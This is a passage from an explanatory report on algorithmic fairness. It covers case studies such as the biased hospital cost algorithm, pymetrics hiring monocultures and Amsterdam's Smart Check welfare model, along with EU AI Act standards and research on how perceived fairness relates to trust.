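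### What the model predicts

A model can predict accurately and still do harm because it predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The hospitals wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

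Black and white patients with the same algorithm score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment, but one gets only $7,000 of it because she cannot take time off work. An algorithm that accurately predicts cost would rank her as the healthier of the two. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm would therefore roughly pass a calibration check against cost but fail one against illness.

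Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%, though no real model would match this ideal selection. They also trained new models, using the same cut-off for every race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

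The lender also has to choose what its model predicts. If the model predicted profit instead of repayment, customers who run up late fees could score higher than customers who pay on time.

A dispute over Facebook's job advertisements is also about the system's goal. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the campaign group Global Witness tested advertisements that did not target either sex. It found that women made up 93% of the audience for preschool teaching jobs in France and 6% for mechanics' jobs. Human rights and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both found in 2025 that the system discriminated. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested in what an advertiser offers. Even if they do this accurately, a woman who would apply for a mechanic's job is still less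 likely to hear about it.

### What people do with a recommendation

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consult a risk score and made release without a money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default, and did so more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same risk level.

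Suppose a tool recommends release without a money bond for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges overrule it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. Then 70 Black defendants are released without a bond, compared with 80 white defendants. An audit of the tool's recommendations alone would not show this difference.

Judges may know things that the score leaves out, and no statistical comparison can rule out every such difference between defendants. Still, an assessor can ask a court or a lender to record each recommendation, the final decision and the reason for any departure. If loan officers excuse a missed payment more often for group A than for group B, the assessor should be able to see it in these records. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not by itself show whether the decisions are fair.

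### Fair stages and an unfair total

Even when every stage passes a test, the process as a whole can fail it. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups with a model, then interviews those who pass:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screening | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview | 300 of 600 (50%) | 217 of 510 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
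| Get a job | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 217 of 1,000 (21.7%) | 0.72 |

Each stage has a ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The screening vendor and the interviewers could each pass an audit of their own stage even though the whole process falls below the threshold. With five stages at 0.95 each, the overall ratio would be 0.77.

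Testing only the overall result would also be a mistake. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a promotion process that began with a written test. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, so Black candidates did better overall. The court held that Black employees who had failed the test could still pursue their claims, because promoting other Black candidates did not restore the chance they had lost at that stage.

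Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento show in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that individual fairness has the same problem. Suppose ten colleges each give one student a 10% chance of admission and a similar student a 2% chance. The gap of eight percentage points might be acceptable at any one college. But if the colleges decide independently, the first student has a 65% chance of getting in somewhere and the second has an 18% chance.

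Their analysis also covers decisions about different things. For example, an employer and a shop selling baby products might compete to show advertisements on the same page. Each treats similar people similarly, but the shop pays more to reach new parents, so new parents rarely see the job advertisement. An assessor who examined either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

### Four million job applications

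Until recently, researchers had little evidence of how such effects add up across employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

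Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the study's analysis a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, the models recommend 58% of applicants for a position. Employers make the final decision, but an applicant without a recommendation is unlikely to advance.

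Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and matches the company's published analysis. But American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test position by position, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant.

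| Group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms. The correction in the last column limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%, or about four of the 82. For white applicants, the test flagged four positions, fewer than it would have if it mostly picked up noise.

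Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, about 26% of all their applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes this as 26% of Black applicants, but 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. If the positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

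These disparities appeared even though the models never saw a name or résumé and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race and that the employees used for training were probably not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation. Another possible explanation is that applicants differed from the people in the company's own tests.

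About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which Bommasani and colleagues think makes their count of affected applications and positions too low. Many applicants were also outside the United States, so the American threshold serves here only as a common benchmark, and a position falling below it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The study still shows a weakness in New York City's bias audits. The city's sample calculation appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers, which would allow pymetrics to report the reassuring ratio of 0.90.

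### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also examined how often a person is rejected everywhere they apply, which they call systemic rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would fail everywhere by bad luck, even if employers' decisions had nothing to do with each other. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated a baseline. Suppose someone applies to three positions that reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants. If the decisions were independent, the chance of three rejections would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%. The baseline is the average of this figure over all applicants who submitted the same number of applications:

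baseline = average over applicants of ∏ (1 − s_j),

where s_j is the share of applicants recommended for position j, and the product covers the positions to which the person applied.

The actual rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. The paper shows the baseline only in a chart, so this estimate of the gap is rough. If every position rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, or 1,100 of the 35,712 people in the data. About 3,600 actually were. The 4% figure for ten applications is much less certain because only 522 people submitted exactly ten. It represents about 21 people, although independent decisions would probably have produced fewer than one.

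Sometimes the cause is a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score both times. But this happened to few applicants. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics stores these results and reuses them for any application within 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application an applicant made in that period.

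For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of rejection by every company was close to the baseline in that experiment, which they take to suggest that the excess may be distinctive of centralised screening. This comparison is less persuasive than the main result, because the experimenters had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in strength, and a weak candidate will tend to fail at many employers even if each has its own human recruiter. Part of the excess at pymetrics could reflect these differences instead of the shared vendor.

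To test whether the people who failed everywhere had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run them through 495 models. They obtained results for 939, each of whom got a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Since people don't apply for 495 kinds of job, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they included only models that had assessed someone who had an application in common with that person. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew random samples of different sizes. People needed 25 applications before their chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

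### Arbitrary decisions at scale

These results help test a claim from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) by Kathleen Creel, who also co-wrote the study, and Deborah Hellman. They argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when they shut people out of opportunities altogether, because someone whom a single employer rejects arbitrarily can usually try elsewhere.

The invented lender, which refuses 140 of the 700 applicants who would repay, shows why scale could matter. Suppose three lenders have these same error rates and everyone applies to all three. All three would refuse about six of the applicants who would repay if their errors are independent, but 140 if they use the same model. In both cases, each lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay, so an audit of any one lender could not reveal the difference.

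However, independent errors also let more bad risks borrow, because they too get three chances. About 358 bad risks get a loan from somebody, compared with 140 under a shared model. A society that wanted more varied lending models would have to accept some of these extra defaults, or find models that are both different and more accurate.

The pymetrics data support the factual part of Creel and Hellman's argument, since rejections fell on the same people more often than they would have if the decisions had been independent. The data do not show that the rejections were arbitrary, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. A person with ten rejections may have been a poor fit each time if the games measure abilities that most of these jobs need, but each rejection was arbitrary if the games measure nothing relevant.

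The simulation also makes it less clear what "shut out" should mean. The least recommended person in the sample would be recommended by 52 of the 495 models, so no arbitrary rule has excluded this person completely. But with four applications chosen at random, this person would have a 64% chance of getting no recommendation, and with ten the chance would still be about a third. Most people in the data applied to only one position that used pymetrics. Someone who gives up after four rejections does not benefit from the other models that would have recommended them.

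Creel and Hellman seem right that repeating one error is worse than making many scattered ones, but complete exclusion is too strict a test of when the repetition becomes wrong. An assessor could estimate how many more applications a person needs because employers' decisions are linked. This requires records from several employers or their common vendor. Outsiders can rarely get these records, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

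### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to follow most of the fairness literature's recommendations when it built Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city then published enough for outsiders to see how it went. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main sources are their joint article, republished as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

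The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more applications with real problems. The model used 15 facts, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' habits. More than half of the cases in the training data counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

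According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a Dutch government database, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision on the application. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. An applicant could go through all this and still receive the right decision, so an assessor who looked only at final decisions would miss the main harm.

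The city's chosen measure reflected this harm. It required the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, to be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
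| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last row suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city rejected the last measure because it concerns the model's efficiency more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is easier to measure because the city needs to know the truth only about people it flags. But equal shares do not give blameless people in each group the same risk of being flagged. In this data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants. The difference would be small among ordinary applicants if almost everyone in both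 groups was blameless.

When the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap in false positive shares almost disappeared.

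Other gaps grew. The difference in how reliable a flag was for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened too. The impossibility results do not show that improving one measure must always worsen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once.

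In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications with problems. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Earlier tests had shown the opposite pattern for both.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants differed from the people in the training data, and the cut-off was probably too low. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of them and 9% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. The pilot was therefore only weak evidence that the model was biased against women, and it was not good evidence that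 the model was fair. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

The city had heard objections well before the pilot. Its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts and leave out age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that running everybody through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told its elected councillors only in the month it planned to start the pilot.

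Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. He also asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Members of the Participation Council thought the real problems were low benefits and constant demands for paperwork. Like Green's critique of formal fairness, these objections concern the model's purpose and the policies around it, and no fairness measure could have answered them.

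In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Screening went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back to them meant choosing a process with its own bias. His objection is fair, because the city held the model to a standard that it did not apply to its staff. But the city had not shown that the model was better than the caseworkers, and the people it was supposed to help had asked the city not to use it. Stopping was reasonable, provided that the city then dealt with the bias in its caseworkers' decisions. As of June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

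### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the process as well as the model. It classes most systems for hiring, credit, education and welfare as high-risk, which would probably include pymetrics, Smart Check and the invented lender if they operated under it today. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

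Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to look for and prevent or correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights. The amendment also lets organisations that use such systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not work, under the conditions in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*. A city like Amsterdam could use such data to look for bias that its own staff introduce.

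Before using a system, public authorities and organisations that assess creditworthiness must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the original Act. The European Commission has sought comments on a questionnaire for this purpose (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The assessment is a natural place to ask whether the system's goal is justified and what happens to people after the system flags them. Amsterdam's experience suggests that the assessment's value will depend on whether an authority is willing to abandon the system when the answers are bad.

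The Act does not say which fairness measure to use. A European standard, prEN 18283, is supposed to supply the method, and companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Work on the standard began in August 2024, and the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set the acceptable error before testing. The provider records all this in a "bias profile" and must then show that the system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until someone proves otherwise. Under that burden of proof, the Amsterdam pilot would have counted as a failure even if the gap between women and men was due to chance.

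The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. This is a serious gap, because the required tests would cover neither the judges in Kentucky nor the linked rejections at pymetrics. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, gives the official scope, which includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and user's own specification of the system. A company that specified cost as its goal might therefore argue that the hospital algorithm worked as intended, although the duty to prevent discrimination would still apply.

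Napolitano also objects that most providers of these systems will assess themselves, and that the bias profile goes to the authorities but not to the people affected. A rejected applicant would have no right to know in advance which measure the company chose or how large a gap it considered acceptable.

Only one standard supporting the Act, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. To speed up the others, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that they could publish a draft without a final formal vote if the public enquiry went well, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

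## Measuring perceived fairness and its link to trust

A lender could meet every requirement of the European standard and still strike its applicants as unfair. Another could treat group B badly and remain popular with everyone who got a loan. An assessor who wants to know whether fairness earns trust has to separate four things that studies often merge:

| Question | Evidence at the invented lender |
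|---|---|
| Is the rule fair by a stated measure? | It approves 80% of good risks in both groups |
| Do people perceive it as fair? | How strongly applicants agree that its procedures are fair |
| Do people trust it? | How strongly applicants agree that they can trust its decisions |
| Do people rely on it? | How often loan officers follow its recommendations, and whether applicants choose it over other lenders |

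Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An applicant may rely on a lender she distrusts because no other lender will consider her. A loan officer may trust a model but override it because the bank pays officers for every loan they make.

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the result is uncertain and you have something to lose. Other definitions are closer to reliance, such as one quoted in *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) that includes a willingness to share tasks with the system. Their review of 329 papers classified only nine under trust and fairness, compared with 53 under trust and explanation or transparency.

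### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness and trust by asking people how much they agree with several statements and averaging the answers. The examples below come from Ashoori and Weisz's study and two others, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) and *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020).

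| Study | Scale | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl | Procedural fairness | "Those procedures are free of bias" |
| Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl | Trustworthiness | "I think I can trust the automated decision system" |
| Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl | Trustworthiness | The system "makes good-quality decisions" |
| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Perceived fairness | "the process described is fair to job-seekers" |
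| Wang, Harper and Zhu | Perceived fairness | The process "will lead the organization to make great hiring decisions" |
| Ashoori and Weisz | Trustworthiness | The process "will produce a fair outcome for the person affected" |

Scales for fairness and trust overlap. Good decisions count towards trust in one study and towards fairness in another, and one of the four statements in Ashoori and Weisz's trust scale is about fairness. This overlap can create a correlation by itself. Suppose people's views on fairness were uncorrelated with their trust. If three statements in a four-statement trust scale measured trust perfectly, the fourth measured fairness perfectly, and the answers to all four varied equally, scores on the trust scale would still have a correlation of 0.32 with scores on a perfect fairness scale.

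Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl found a correlation of 0.78 between perceived procedural fairness and perceived trustworthiness among 58 people. That is too strong to be chance, even in a small sample. But every statement in both scales is favourable to the system, so someone who tends to agree with statements will score high on both. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that making a system fairer would make people trust it more. To find that out, researchers have to change something about the system or the decision and see how people respond.

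### Winning, losing and unequal error rates

Wang, Harper and Zhu studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers read that a new algorithm would examine their work history and decide whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. In fact, the researchers assigned passes and fails at random. Some workers saw error rates of about 6% for every group, while others saw unequal rates, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Everyone then rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale.

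Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. For workers who had expected to pass, the researchers' regression implies these average ratings:

| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Workers who passed under the biased algorithm gave it higher fairness ratings than the even-handed algorithm got from workers who failed under it. If approval had the same effect at the invented lender, the average fairness rating would be 0.31 points higher in group A than in group B only because more people in group A got loans. Approving everyone would raise the lender's overall fairness rating by 0.67 points, although 1,160 of the 1,300 new borrowers would default.

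This experiment is more convincing than most because the workers believed the decision was real. The effect of winning also has some support outside AI. Wang, Harper and Zhu cite a survey of 209 litigants in which those who got favourable rulings saw court officials as fairer. The rulings were not randomly assigned, though, so the winners may really have had fairer hearings.

The effect of unequal error rates depended heavily on who had built the algorithm. When the organisation published nothing about the algorithm, used hand-written rules and had no human review, unequal error rates lowered the rating by about 1.07 points if an outside company had built the algorithm, but by only 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had built it. This suggests that people judge the same gap in error rates differently depending on whom they hold responsible. The difference is statistically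 strong, but the researchers had not predicted it, so the result needs to be replicated.

The experiment varied how fair the algorithm was but included no questions about trust, so it can't show how much trust a lender would lose by having unequal error rates. A new version could test this by asking workers separate questions about trust and then giving them a choice with something at stake, such as whether to let the algorithm assess them again or wait longer for a human.

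### Explaining the same system differently

In the pilot study by Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, people read about an automated system that had refused someone a home loan. All the refusals came from the same model, and only the explanation varied. One group saw the facts the model had used. A second group also saw those facts ranked by importance. A third group saw both, plus three changes that would each have led to approval, such as a repayment period of 408 months instead of 480.

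| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Facts only | Facts and ranking | Facts, ranking and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

For both ratings, only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and the fairness difference weakened once the researchers accounted for participants' gender. They urge "utmost caution" because the sample was small. If the effect is real, a lender could gain almost a full point of trust without changing any of its decisions. Some of that added trust could be reasonable, since a person might learn from the ranking that the model gave most weight to credit history and least to gender.

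In Ashoori and Weisz's study, each of 320 people read one scenario about an AI model used in setting a prison sentence and one about a model used in planning meals. Average trust was 2.4 on a four-point scale when the scenario promised that information about the model's training, testing and accuracy would be available, and 2.0 when it said that no such information would be. A willingness to publish test results is some evidence of good faith, but the participants never saw the information, so they couldn't tell whether the model was accurate.

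In other studies, openness has not consistently helped. In the experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu, telling workers that the organisation published details of its algorithm had no significant effect on average, and it made unequal error rates more damaging. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes a study with the encouraging result that people's views followed the facts: explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people understand that shares were uneven, and raised it when the shares were equal.

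The style of explanation also affects how fair a decision seems. The same review reports a 2018 finding that people saw a decision as less fair when the explanation pointed to similar past cases than when it described what would have changed the result. *Explaining Models* (2019) also found that explanations based on past cases seemed less fair than some other kinds, although the differences fell just short of statistical significance. People who already trusted machine learning became more confident that a prediction was fair when they saw an explanation of the model as a whole, so an explanation's effect can depend on what people believed beforehand.

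### From perceptions to reliance

A loan officer relies on a model appropriately if she follows its recommendations when they are right and overrides them when they are wrong. Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100. An officer who always follows it will be right 80 times. An officer who overrides 20 recommendations at random will, on average, reverse 16 right ones and four wrong ones, and will be right only 68 times. An assessor who knew only that she followed 80% of the recommendations might think she was using her judgment. The assessor also needs to know that she followed 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones.

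Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied this kind of reliance in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI system's help. Explanations affected how fair the system seemed, and perceived fairness was related to how often people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the job. Their suspicion of bias was reasonable, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

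*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people notice when a model used a protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy for one. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biases. Telling people about the bias, or about what the proxy stood for, reduced this effect when the model used a proxy.

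Explanations that address fairness directly may work better than lists of important facts. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an empirical study of parole decisions, reports that people working with AI made fairer decisions when given such explanations. Studies like these record what people do as well as what they say, so they provide better evidence about reliance than questionnaires. However, their participants were not making decisions about real prisoners or applicants.

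### The criteria people choose for themselves

In most of these studies, people react to a system that someone else has described. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) instead asked people without AI expertise to assess the fairness of a credit model themselves. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants decided which facts about applicants should not lead to unfair results, chose a fairness measure for each one and said how much unfairness they would accept.

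The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed the choices of 26. They left out four who cared less about results than about which facts the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan. The 26 chose about six facts each. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people choosing each, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which no discrimination law covers. The participants made 128 pairings of a fact with a measure:

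| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of their own, often combining others | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Equal selection rates among people alike on legitimate factors | 18 |
| Similar people get similar results | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

This study's version of counterfactual fairness changes one fact in the file and keeps the rest the same, so it is closer to swapping the name on a résumé than to the causal test that Kusner and colleagues proposed. The participants' choices show that they disliked a model reacting to irrelevant facts, but don't show that they would approve of everything that passes this test.

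The participants also set strict limits. Only five chose equalised odds for foreign-worker status, and they accepted an average deviation of 3.2%. Luo and colleagues contrast such limits with the 20% that American law has traditionally allowed and the 10% common among developers, but the comparison is loose because the percentages refer to different measures. Applying such a strict limit also requires a lot of data. If a lender gave everyone the same 70% chance of approval and had 100 applicants in each of two groups, luck alone would produce a gap in selection rates of more than 3.2 percentage points about 60% of the time.

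Nobody chose demographic parity, but *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier study in which it came closest to non-experts' idea of fairness. That study concerned predictions of crime and skin cancer, so people may want different measures for different decisions. Methods also differ. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) notes that many studies infer people's preferred measure from the models they pick, without explaining the measures to them. It proposes explaining the measures to each person before small groups negotiate a shared choice, and tries this with 18 people in a credit example. An assessor who must choose one measure could use a similar process.

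People may also accept unequal results if they think the groups really differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), participants judged an imaginary system for predicting cancer in two racial groups. They learned how accurate a model would be if developers trained it on each group separately, then rated three versions of a joint system. One question used these figures:

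| | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 88% | 78% |
| Joint system, equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Joint system, equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Joint system, gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or their accuracy was unknown, participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint system that preserved the gap. Its lead over the system that gave both groups the average accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead over the system that gave both groups the higher accuracy was less certain.

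This preference is strange because equality at the higher level would prevent 100 errors in every 1,000 race B patients without adding any for race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that a system could achieve 88% for both groups without some hidden drawback.

The study is about groups with different base rates, but it varied accuracy instead because the researchers thought base rates would confuse people. Someone who accepts lower accuracy for a group whose cancers are harder to detect might still object to a lender approving fewer people from a poorer group. The sample was also unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 85 finished it and passed the checks on their answers, and 52 of those 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the scale's midpoint.

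### Whether passing a test is a reason to trust

People can trust an unfair system or distrust a fair one, so none of these studies settles whether passing a fairness test gives people good reason to trust a system. There is a simple argument that it can. If the invented lender shows that it approves 80% of good risks in both groups, someone in group B has evidence that it does not refuse good risks from her group more often than those from group A. She could reasonably trust it more in that respect than a lender that had never checked.

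How much passing a fairness test should increase trust in a lender depends on how easily an unfair lender could pass. Suppose half of all lenders are fair, and a test passes 90% of fair lenders and 30% of unfair ones. A lender that passes then has a 75% chance of being fair. If lenders may try several measures and publish only the best result, perhaps 80% of the unfair ones will pass at least one. If the pass rate for fair lenders is still 90%, the chance that a passing lender is fair falls to 53%, barely above the 50% before the test.

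A lender can measure disparity as the difference between two groups' selection rates or as their ratio, and Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* that the two measures can identify different groups as the worst treated. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 4% of another for large loans, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 0.50. If it approves 70% and 90% for small loans, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is 0.78. The disparity is therefore greater for small loans when measured by the difference, but greater for large loans when measured by the ratio.

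The main warning from one study is that a correction can make a system fair on average but unfair in particular places. Researchers trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then gave each racial group its own cut-off so that the model would identify high earners equally well in every group. This national correction reduced the average gap from 0.258 to 0.119, but its effects within states were uneven. In Connecticut, the original model identified Asian high earners more often than average, while the corrected model identified them less often than average. In some states, accuracy fell by as much as 10%.

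Some combinations of state and race contain few people, so part of this unevenness may be chance. A separate correction for each of five clusters of similar states reduced the average gap further, to 0.105, and lost less accuracy. The example therefore gives little support for leaving models uncorrected, but it shows why a national average can mislead, since opposite gaps can cancel out, as with fairness gerrymandering. Someone in a state where the model serves her group badly still has good reason to distrust it.

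A further objection is that people may have good reason to distrust the institution that uses the model. A fairness test shows how a rule treated past applicants, but trust also depends on what people expect the lender to do next. The lender could change the cut-off, sell applicants' data or ignore their appeals. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to the purpose of Smart Check.

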